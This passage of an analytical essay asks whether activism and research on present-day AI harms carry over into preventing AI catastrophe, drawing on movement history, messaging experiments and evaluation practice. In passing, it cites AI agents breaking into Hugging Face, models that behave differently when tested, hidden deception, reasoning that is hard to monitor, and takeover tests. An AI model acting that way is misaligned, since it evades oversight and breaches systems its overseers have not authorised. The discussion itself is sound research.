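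The antiwar movement also provides one of the better examples of activists reusing old contacts. In 2002, the coalition Win Without War formed to oppose an invasion of Iraq. According to Van Dyke and Amos, past collaborations and the connections of five key activists explain which organisations joined. The contacts existed before the coalition and the activists demonstrably used them, which meets two of the three tests for transfer. The third test is whether the coalition would have gained the same allies without those contacts. Many organisations already opposed the approaching war, and some of them would surely have found each other anyway. The old contacts may have saved weeks, which could matter a good deal when an invasion is months away.

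Many of the antiwar movement's supporters were Democrats who blamed Republican leaders for the war. When their party won the White House in 2008, they stopped taking part and an antiwar coalition broke up, although American troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. These supporters were loyal to their party before they joined the movement, and that loyalty outlasted their interest in the war.

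### When activists leave for another cause

The antiwar movement grew partly at another movement's expense. In late 1999 a coalition of more than 700 organisations brought trade unionists, environmentalists and students together in Seattle to protest against the World Trade Organization. Many observers expected a lasting American movement for what its members called global justice. The movement flourished in Europe but stagnated in the United States.

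Hadden and Tarrow (2008), in *Spillover or Spillout?*, compared the movement on the two continents and gathered new data on organising in Seattle after 1999. They attribute the American decline to three factors. The authorities became more repressive towards transnational protest after September 2001, and politicians linked all transnational activism with global terrorism. The movement also suffered from what Hadden and Tarrow call spillout, the loss of activists and energy to another cause, as activists turned from global economic institutions to domestic protest, above all against the war.

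Global justice groups had planned large demonstrations for the World Bank and International Monetary Fund meetings in Washington at the end of September 2001. The two institutions cancelled the meetings after the September 11th attacks. Gillham and Edwards's *Global Justice Protesters Respond to the September 11th Terrorist Attacks* examines how the groups reacted in the three weeks after the attacks. Some called off their protests, and others marched against the coming war instead.

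Whether spillout is bad depends on which cause one cares about. The antiwar movement benefited from the arrival of practised organisers. Someone who wants only to prevent an AI catastrophe could therefore welcome spillout from work on deepfakes or bias, but would have reason to fear safety researchers and campaigners moving into child protection and staying there. An organisation that cares about both present-day harms and catastrophe has to count the loss to one cause as well as the gain to the other.

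Activists can also take up a second cause without leaving the first. The World Social Forum, a regular gathering of the global justice movement, helped set off the worldwide demonstrations against the Iraq war in February 2003, and much of the European movement remained active. The American case combines spillout with repression and the national shock of the attacks, so we can't tell how many activists would have left if the attacks had not happened.

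Even when activists stay and learn from each other, what they learn may not suit their circumstances. Activists in New York and Toronto heard about the Seattle tactics from much the same sources and through similar networks. The tactics took hold in one city, but activists in the other had largely abandoned them within a few years.

### What holds a coalition together

Advocates of the capacity claim mention coalitions more often than any other asset, so it matters how coalitions form and how long they last. Van Dyke and Amos identify five conditions that help coalitions form: existing ties between people, suitable organisational structures, compatible ideas and identities, an external opportunity or threat, and enough money and time. Ties are especially important. When day-care workers in Berlin went on strike, the city's feminist organisations did not join them, partly because no one inside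 those organisations had the connections to make the workers' case.

Compatible ideas matter less when coalition partners don't have to work closely together. In the late nineteenth century, three American organisations campaigned for pure food for different reasons. The Farmers' Alliance blamed adulterated food on big business in the East, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union argued that impure food led to diseased appetites and drinking, and the National Consumers' League held that women had a duty to protect the household. These differences seem to have made the coalition broader. Partners who attend the same meetings and plan events together need more agreement. A formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands had trouble mobilising people because its members could not settle their differences over strategy and framing.

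The best evidence that a coalition can create something new comes from the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, which brought trade unions and environmental groups together for ten years. As they worked together, member organisations began to support and act on issues they had previously taken no position on. This is close to what advocates of the capacity claim hope for. But the network relied on the unions for staff and communications. When those resources declined, old ideological differences and failures of communication became more damaging, and the network collapsed.

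A coalition can also end because circumstances change. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, worked with the National Organization for Women in the early 1970s on the Equal Rights Amendment and against sexual and domestic violence. Feminist organisations did not yet focus on abortion often. It became a central issue for them after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and Feminists for Life had increasing difficulty finding partners. Two groups that agree on chatbots and children might likewise find that they disagree on the most important issue once a government seriously considers halting AI development.

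Weaker partners may have to change what they ask for. In the 1990s the Ogoni, an indigenous people of the Niger Delta, wanted above all to secure their rights and autonomy. To win the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, they put more emphasis on environmental damage and economic exploitation. They gained powerful allies, while neighbouring peoples with similar grievances did not. Van Dyke and Amos use the case to show that help from richer partners can have drawbacks. These fall mostly on the partner with fewer resources, and membership also takes staff time that a small organisation may not have.

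The evidence on whether coalitions win is thin, as the two reviewers themselves say. In a comparison of five Latin American countries, movements against market reforms did better where activists had formed broad coalitions. Breadth may have given these movements power, but the most unpopular reforms may also have been both the easiest to defeat and the easiest to unite people against.

### From landmines to autonomous weapons

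One sequence of campaigns is long enough and well enough documented for us to apply the tests for transfer. The campaigns targeted anti-personnel landmines, then cluster munitions, then autonomous weapons, and the last of these concerns AI.

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments were then discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 1996 those talks produced new restrictions but no ban. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where states that wanted to keep their mines could not veto it. The result was the Ottawa Treaty, which 122 states signed in December 1997. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

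The second campaign, against cluster munitions, followed the same course. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act much like landmines. Many of the same organisations formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. Talks in the consensus forum failed again in 2006, a few months after Israel dropped huge numbers of cluster munitions on southern Lebanon. Norway took the role Canada had played, and 94 states signed a ban in Oslo in December 2008. The two campaigns later merged. The landmine campaigners already published a yearly report on whether governments kept their promises, and they extended it to the new treaty.

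The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed in 2012. Its first coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked on both earlier campaigns, and so had Stephen Goose, who ran that organisation's arms division. Jody Williams was another founder. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who had helped lead the cluster munitions campaign, brought in a new organisation, Article 36, which popularised the demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Mines Action Canada took part in all three campaigns.

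| | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Did the asset exist first? | Yes: the landmine coalition, its contacts in government and its method of leaving a blocked forum | Yes: the staff and organisations of both earlier campaigns |
| Did people use it? | Yes, including the method | Yes for people and organisations; the method has not produced a treaty |
| Would it have been missing otherwise? | Probably, at least in part | Partly: scientists were already organising, but had no comparable campaign |

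The move from landmines to cluster munitions is about as clear a historical case of transfer as we are likely to find, though the third test still leaves some doubt. Human Rights Watch had been investigating cluster munitions since the Kosovo war of 1999, Norway had its own reasons and money, and the war in Lebanon created an urgency that campaigners could not have created themselves. Perhaps a ban would have come anyway, later or in a weaker form. But these campaigners and diplomats had walked out of the same forum ten years earlier and knew that doing so could work, and it is hard to see who else could have given governments that confidence.

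Some of the concern and expertise behind the campaign against autonomous weapons came from academics and AI researchers, and would have existed without the landmine campaign. A group of roboticists, philosophers and other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, three years before the humanitarian organisations arrived. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter against autonomous weapons from researchers in AI and robotics. The veterans of the landmine campaign added an international organisation experienced in briefing diplomats and coordinating groups in dozens of countries.

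Even this is not always necessary. In 1995 governments agreed, inside the consensus forum, to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross pressed for the ban without a mass coalition behind them. The major military powers had little attachment to the weapon, which may explain the ban better than the campaign does.

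The third campaign, on autonomous weapons, has stalled. Governments began discussing these weapons in 2014 in the Geneva forum, which decides by consensus. In 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on their dangers by 152 votes to 4, which showed that many states were sympathetic. But the talks stayed in Geneva, where the consensus rule had blocked the earlier bans, and in November 2026 Russian and American opposition again kept treaty negotiations off the agenda.

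Great-power opposition cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and other states went ahead without them. Three differences between the weapons seem to matter more. A landmine is a definite object, whereas autonomy is a matter of degree and may depend on a software update. The earlier campaigners could bring survivors who had lost limbs to speak to diplomats, but when the campaign against autonomous weapons started, most victims were still in the future. Finally, mines and cluster bombs were old weapons that many armies could do without. Armies expect autonomous weapons to become more important, so a treaty that only uninterested states sign may be worth much less.

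The gains of the first two campaigns have also proved less durable than they seemed. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack. The organisations and their expertise have lasted more than thirty years, but the precedent they set has weakened just when they need it to campaign against the next weapon.

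### How close is AI to these cases?

The AI case is easier than most of these in one respect. People who work on present-day harms and people who work on catastrophe study the same technology, deal with the same few companies and often address the same officials, so they have more in common than feminists and nuclear disarmers did. But contact was among the best predictors of shared goals in New York, and the AI ethics and AI safety communities have spent much of their time apart or at odds. Their methods also differ, so an organisation that investigates a welfare agency's software may have few tactics to exchange with one that does mathematical research on future systems.

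The danger is also less visible. Peace campaigners in the 1980s could point to Hiroshima. People who worry about loss of control can point to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, but nobody died in it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had a similar difficulty, even though armed drones were already familiar from the news. A movement skilled at presenting victims' testimony has less use for that skill when there are no victims yet.

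The campaigns to ban landmines and freeze the arms race also had simple demands that specified what governments should do. People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether governments should halt development, license it, require tests or pay for technical research. Experienced campaigners can help to win a policy once someone has chosen it, but they cannot supply a way of controlling a superhuman system if researchers have not found one. A strong coalition might even commit too early to a measure that is easy to explain but does little.

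Sociologists mostly measured outcomes by counting protests, organisations and participants. If what happens with AI depends on a few companies and officials rather than on public pressure, these counts are a poor guide to what would help.

Time is the other constraint. The Cluster Munition Coalition was founded eleven years after the landmine campaign, and the campaign on autonomous weapons nine years after that. Minkoff's estimates, which use a two-year lag, suggest that some influence spreads much faster. An organisation that starts building a coalition on deepfakes today might have useful contacts within a year or two. But the reputation and method that Norway's diplomats relied on in 2006 took more than a decade to build, and many people in AI safety do not expect to have that long.

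## Does concern about today's harms lead people to worry about catastrophe?

Activists carry skills and contacts into a second cause only if they come to care about it. The gateway claim is that people who start out worried about deepfakes or discrimination go on to worry about AI catastrophe. Nobody seems to have tested this properly. The largest experiment mainly examined the reverse, whether warnings of catastrophe affect concern about present harms. Others compare messages but don't follow up the people who respond to them.

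Suppose a parent hears about sexual deepfakes at a local school. The news may use up the parent's capacity to worry about AI, so that a later report about runaway agents worries them less, an effect called crowding out. The news may instead leave the parent's opinion of runaway agents unchanged, or make the parent wonder what else AI companies have failed to control. Only the last reaction supports the gateway claim. Parents will react differently, so an experiment that finds no average effect may include some who became more afraid of catastrophe and others who became less afraid.

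Ordinary polls can't separate these reactions. Anxious people tend to report more worry about nearly everything, so worry about deepfakes and worry about extinction would be correlated in a poll even if neither caused the other.

### A finite pool of worry

The best-known argument for crowding out is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber and others developed in research on climate change. Under this hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Some of the early evidence came from farmers in Argentina, who reported less worry about politics as they worried more about the climate, although the political situation had not improved.

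The pandemic was a much bigger test. If the hypothesis was right, a new and deadly disease should have reduced concern about climate change. British researchers surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern had fallen. The respondents even rated climate change as a bigger threat than Covid-19. Surveys in other countries also gave the hypothesis little support, and in some, the people who worried most about the virus tended to worry more about the climate too.

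Climate change did get less attention, with people posting less about it on Twitter while the virus dominated the news. So people can apparently keep worrying about one danger while mostly discussing another. For AI policy, a loss of attention may matter more than a loss of worry, because legislators' time is limited.

Climate change is an imperfect guide to AI. By 2020 most British adults had been hearing about it for decades, whereas opinions about an AI catastrophe are newer and probably easier to change. Deepfakes and runaway agents also both involve AI, so fear of one could spread to the other more easily than fear of the virus could spread to climate change.

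### From catastrophe to present harm

The main evidence about AI itself comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain) to test whether talk of extinction from AI distracts the public from its present harms, as critics claim.

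Participants in each treatment group read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, one only about present harms, and one only about benefits. A control group read nothing. The texts were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this "capability" question mixed up probability and seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third experiment used all of these questions.

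The table shows the average change among people who read about existential threats, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few will look significant by chance. The adjusted P-value corrects for this, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
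|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
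| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people take present harms less seriously, and in the first experiment people also rated AI as more capable of causing those harms. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result suggests that reading about existential threats distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about these threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, though the adjusted P-value narrowly missed significance. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce the drop. Its published estimate and unadjusted P-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely under those conditions. However, the second experiment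 differed from the third in that half its participants were British and each participant rated one statement per category instead of all the statements.

Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. That caution fits the data. Participants answered questions straight after reading a handful of headlines, so their answers can't show what years of coverage would do.

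The main limitation for the capacity claim is that this evidence shows how reading about catastrophe affects concern about present harms. Advocates of child safety work as preparation for catastrophe need to know the reverse, how reading about present harms affects people's views of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi collected data that could be used to test this, because some participants read only about present harms and then rated existential risks. The article plots each group's average ratings in the third experiment, but its main text doesn't estimate this effect. The data and code are public, so another researcher could easily calculate it. If reading about present harms raised concern about existential risks, that would be the first direct experimental support for the gateway claim, though only for a change of opinion lasting a few minutes.

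### Attention outside the laboratory

Attention may be scarcer in institutions than in individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as humanlike, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms. It leaves open whether such talk changes institutions' agendas, what funders pay for and what regulators monitor.

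Late in 2023, an AI governance researcher who leaned towards the safety side looked at policy, web searches, social media and funding for signs that warnings of extinction, prominent since the spring, had drawn attention away from present-day harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Well-known critics from AI ethics gained Twitter followers faster than before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

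The researcher also estimated how searches about extinction risk affected other searches, controlling for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in extinction searches was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Britain's AI summit that November was evidence for the opposing view, that concern about extinction draws attention away from other AI issues, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

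*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) draws on this analysis to conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". That seems fair, given what critics had shown by then. But interest in AI of every kind grew enormously after ChatGPT appeared, so present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings of extinction. A few months is also too short to judge the effect on funding, because foundations often plan their grants long in advance.

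All of this concerns how talk of catastrophe affects work on present harms. Even if that effect is small, the reverse effect could be large, because issues such as child safety already have more popular support.

### What moves people to act

Campaigners often care more about what people will do than what they worry about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

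Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, and their best result was fourth out of six, among 18- to 24-year-olds.

These scores are relative because respondents have to choose a least persuasive message from every set of four, even if they find all four persuasive. The scores also measure only what people think would make them act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and many felt that retraining was their own responsibility.

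Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and better than messages about inequality and mental health, which are present-day concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the weapons messages' score. An attack with an AI-designed biological weapon would be a catastrophe, so the public may dislike messages about extinction or rogue machines in particular rather than messages about catastrophe in general. A campaigner could then talk about a catastrophe that people find easier to picture, without first raising present harms.

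Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, followed with a trial in March 2026. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donors, the group planned to divide participants among eight conditions, have them consider different AI harms, and measure both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition. The eventual British trial randomised 3,467 adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm reportedly scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

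The index presumably rates harms against one another, since the top harm scored exactly 100. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of people who read about extinction were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation. The most useful comparison here would be between the signing rates of people who read about extinction and people who read about no harm.

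Extinction was a poor opening message in both studies. Jobs ranked first in the American study but well behind the environment in the British one. The countries, methods and lists of harms all differed, so there is no single best issue to start with. News also changes the ranking quickly.

Messages about extinction may do badly partly because it has no victims yet. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which people read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers that resemble their own experience. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations directly on messages about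 AI.

### Has fear of losing control fallen?

Some campaigners argue for starting with present harms by citing a fall in public concern about losing control of AI, from 67% to 36% in two years. They attribute the figures to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to engage the public in AI issues. If the figures are correct, they would suggest that years of warnings had backfired.

The claim doesn't hold up well. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced its survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, does not list such a fall among its key findings. Trippenbach and Scala, who both work for Seismic, describe concern about loss of control in their paper as "holding steady" at about 60%, citing Seismic's own survey and a British government survey from 2023.

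Those two surveys are a weak basis for any trend because they covered different sets of countries. The earlier one, *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, was commissioned by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and covered nine countries, including Canada and Japan. Seismic surveyed the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.

Question wording matters at least as much. In CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, a separate British survey from 2023, 34% of people named loss of control as one of the main risks of AI. That is about as low as the figure to which concern supposedly fell two years later. People are more likely to say they are concerned about something when asked about it directly than to name it as a top risk, so comparing answers to the two kinds of question can make concern appear to have collapsed when it has not.

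General worry about AI has, if anything, grown. Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, a survey of about 5,600 American adults in early 2025, reports a rise since 2023, though 37% worried "only a little bit" and 19% not at all. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain too.

Polls that ask about catastrophe can find high levels of concern. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would advance beyond human control. It is hard to believe that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity but worry only a little. Many probably agree with an alarming statement when polled and then forget about it.

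If half the public already says that AI may well destroy humanity, there isn't much need for present harms to introduce the idea. To serve as a gateway, they would have to lead people to spend time on what is now a casual opinion.

### Moving the same audience from one danger to the other

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing that strategy. In July and August 2026, the firm tested messages on separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious expected to win participants' trust by starting with current concerns such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, and then to use that trust to raise the subject of catastrophe.

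In the first round this didn't work well. After the part on current problems, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face came out. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in, and participants who might have dismissed talk of catastrophe as scaremongering now found it plausible. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

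The second script also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with a more popular one that AI is dehumanising. Every group that heard about the break-in had first heard about jobs and children, so the tests can't show whether that opening helped. Focus groups are also small, and their members influence one another.

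Still, across the rounds, concern about jobs and children did not by itself make catastrophe believable to conservatives, while an incident that resembled the catastrophe apparently did. Perhaps present-day incidents with agents lead people to worry about catastrophe, but deepfakes and biased lending hardly do. If so, this effect is little reason to work on present harms in general, and someone who cares only about catastrophe could simply publicise the incidents.

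Google searches provide slight evidence for a broader effect. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly in August 2025, when searches about suicides linked to chatbots rose much more. They regard the first rise as a by-product of the second. That is roughly what the gateway claim predicts, but anonymous search totals can't show whether the same people made both searches or whether news reports simply mentioned both subjects.

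Engagious also found in the first round that participants supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reporting. Where support doesn't depend on that worry, campaigners don't need to change anyone's mind about extinction to get such a law. Leading people from concern about today's harms to worry about catastrophe then matters mainly for recruiting those who will keep working on the problem after the law passes.

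### The missing follow-up

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They call this path contingent and warn that it could end with age limits on chatbots. Their test, like Social Change Lab's, shows which message gets a response but not what the people who responded do next.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaigner contacts 1,000 people about children and chatbots, and 300 sign a petition. Six months later, 10% of those 300, or 30 people, also sign a petition about losing control of AI. If the campaigner had contacted the same 1,000 people about loss of control at the start, perhaps only 50 would have signed. The message about children was six times as popular but still led to fewer signatures on the petition about loss of control. To do better, it would have to lead more than one in six of its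 signers to sign the second petition, not counting those who would have signed it anyway.

Older psychology research gives reasons to expect either result. In a 1966 experiment in California, householders who had agreed to a small request were later much more likely to let strangers put a large, ugly road safety sign on their lawn, even when the first request had been to sign a petition about keeping the state beautiful. Later studies found smaller effects on average. On the other hand, people sometimes take a single step against a danger and feel that they have done their part, so a parent who has signed a petition about chatbots may feel that they have already dealt with AI.

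A follow-up experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly divide people into four groups and give each a real chance to act:

- One group reads about a present harm, such as chatbots and children.
- Another reads the same text with a passage explaining how the same failures could lead to catastrophe.
- Another reads about catastrophe alone.
- A control group reads about a cause unrelated to AI.

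Several months later, an organisation with no visible link to the first campaign would ask everyone to act on catastrophic risk, such as by signing a petition with a name and email address, giving money or coming to a meeting. If the people who had read about a present harm acted more often than the control group, that would be evidence that concern about present harms leads people to act on catastrophic risk. If they acted less often, one concern had crowded out the other. The group that read the additional passage would test Trippenbach and colleagues' view that campaigners have to make the connection deliberately. The group that read only about catastrophe would show whether raising that risk directly works better.

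The researchers would have to count everyone they had assigned to a group, including those who ignored the first petition. People who sign one petition tend to sign others anyway, so counting only signers would make almost any campaign appear to lead people to support another.

The experiment would cost a modest amount if action was fairly common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% in the share of people who act, at the usual level of significance, it would need about 2,200 people per group, or 8,800 in all. Based on Social Change Lab's budget, recruitment would cost about $4 to $8 per participant, or roughly $36,000 to $72,000 in total. Rarer actions would require a larger sample, with about 11,600 people per group needed to detect a rise from 1% to 1.4%.

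Even a good experiment of this kind would miss some of what the gateway claim describes, because reading a text is a weak substitute for spending two years in a campaign, making friends and hearing allies' other concerns. Organisations could study this with their own records. A child safety group that later asks its members to support a law on dangerous AI models could compare responses by the year members joined, or delay its first message on the subject for a random half of them.

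## Do the technical and investigative skills carry over?

Skills can carry over from work on present-day AI harms to preventing catastrophe even when the concerns behind that work don't. The skills that matter most are auditing a model, explaining what happens inside it, training it to behave well, and investigating incidents. People in AI ethics and AI safety practise versions of all four, often under the same names, but the tasks can differ a good deal.

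### Two audits compared

Suppose a company uses AI to decide which job applicants to interview, and an auditor checks the system for sex discrimination. The system picked 300 of the 1,000 men (30%) and 168 of the 800 women (21%). The impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher one, is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb that American regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. With this many applicants, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the auditor still has to check whether a real job requirement explains it.

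Now suppose another auditor has to find out whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. There are no records of past decisions to examine, and nobody can run the real experiment. The auditor designs harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills and gives them to 40 novices, half with the model and half with only the internet. Seven people (35%) succeed with the model and four (20%) without it. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +42 percentage points. The model may be no help or a great deal of help, and the company still has to decide whether to release it.

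| | Bias audit of a hiring system | Evaluation for a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Records of real applicants | Harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones |
| Measure | Ratio between groups' selection rates | How much better people do with the model, or what the model can do alone |
| Threshold | A long-standing rule of thumb, such as 0.8 | Usually a level of capability that the developer has chosen |
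| Who may look | Often the public, at least at a summary, which New York City has required since 2023 | Few people, because the tasks and results could help an attacker |

Fairness auditors and capability evaluators both need to choose a fair comparison, collect enough data, and write a report that stands up to a company's lawyers. Both also need to ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to, so someone who has learned to distrust a fairness score already has a habit that a capability evaluator needs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 research papers from AI ethics and AI safety and found this concern in both fields. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks come without a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true may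 only detect whether the sentence contains a word like "not".

Other auditing habits could mislead an evaluator. The hiring audit measures what a system usually does, while a capability evaluation has to find the most a model can do. An evaluator who gives the model poor instructions or too little time will underestimate the danger. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a simple program that ranks job applicants cannot do.

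The statistics also differ, because discrimination shows up in averages, while a catastrophe might need only one failure. If an evaluator runs 1,000 independent trials and never sees the dangerous behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence). At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

In the comments on Paul Christiano's *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), a reader asked how to judge whether GPT-4 might kill everyone. Christiano, an alignment researcher, said he would first test whether a model could take over if it tried, and then look for reasons why its training might lead it to try. If both seemed plausible, the developers would have to produce evidence that it wouldn't. He thought GPT-4 passed mainly because it wasn't capable enough. A bias auditor would recognise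 the demand for evidence from the developer, but has probably never had to ask what a system would do if it were trying to cause harm.

### Explaining what happens inside a model

AI ethics researchers study explanations that people need to contest a decision, such as why a hiring system turned them down and what would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation might show that an applicant would have got an interview with two more years of experience. AI safety researchers more often work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computation inside a model that produced its behaviour. Their results are usually for developers who want to monitor or control the model.

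AI ethics and AI safety share some technical tools. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, both fields use counterfactual explanations and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output. Both also use autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity in a form easier to analyse. Autoencoders help ethics researchers find bias and help safety researchers identify the concepts a model uses. Circuit analysis, which traces a behaviour to specific connected parts of a network, is well established in safety but not yet widely used in ethics.

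A researcher who has used autoencoders to look for bias could therefore start looking for deception with familiar software, but the results would be harder to check. In a bias study, the researcher knows each applicant's sex and can test whether the model's internal activity reflects it. To check for deception, the researcher would need to know what the model represents as true, which is itself uncertain.

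Lately, skills have mostly moved in the other direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks to work on concrete problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including work on why a model misbehaved in a particular case.

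One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Examining a model's internals may be the only way to find what its written reasoning leaves out.

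People who developed these methods with far more advanced AI in mind are thus using them on today's failures, whereas the capacity claim requires skills developed on present-day harms to carry over to preventing catastrophe. The work may still help later if methods that improve through use on current models also work on their successors, but the people doing it were already concerned about catastrophe.

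### Christiano's distinction and Casper's reply

Researchers already disagreed in 2022 about how much work on today's systems helps with later ones, but the two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Christiano works on alignment mainly because of the risk, which he puts at 10–20%, that unaligned AI causes an irreversible catastrophe. But he also thinks researchers can develop alignment techniques on existing systems and learn from the results.

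Christiano worried that if companies use alignment mostly to make their chatbots inoffensive, people who find those chatbots annoying might turn against alignment itself. Christiano thinks developers, customers and legislators should decide what a chatbot may say about politics or sex, and wants alignment researchers to stay out of that decision.

One reader gave the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 as an example. Its maker had retrained it on pictures with the sexual content filtered out, users were angry, and the reader knew of someone who bought a powerful machine to train their own version. This is only an anecdote, and the filter also seems to have removed many ordinary pictures of people and made the generator worse at drawing people, which would have annoyed users anyway.

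In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near-term applications*, Casper (2022) found it hard to imagine making today's AI work well for people without developing tools that others could reuse when the stakes are higher. For example, safe driverless cars need ways to detect unfamiliar situations, and good recommendation systems have to infer what people want from what they click on. Casper also thought that safety researchers' dismissal of present-day work was causing far more hostility than inoffensive chatbots were, but based this largely on personal conversations. One commenter disagreed, saying that the engineers building AI dislike campaigners against bias and that safety researchers would gain by keeping their distance from those campaigners.

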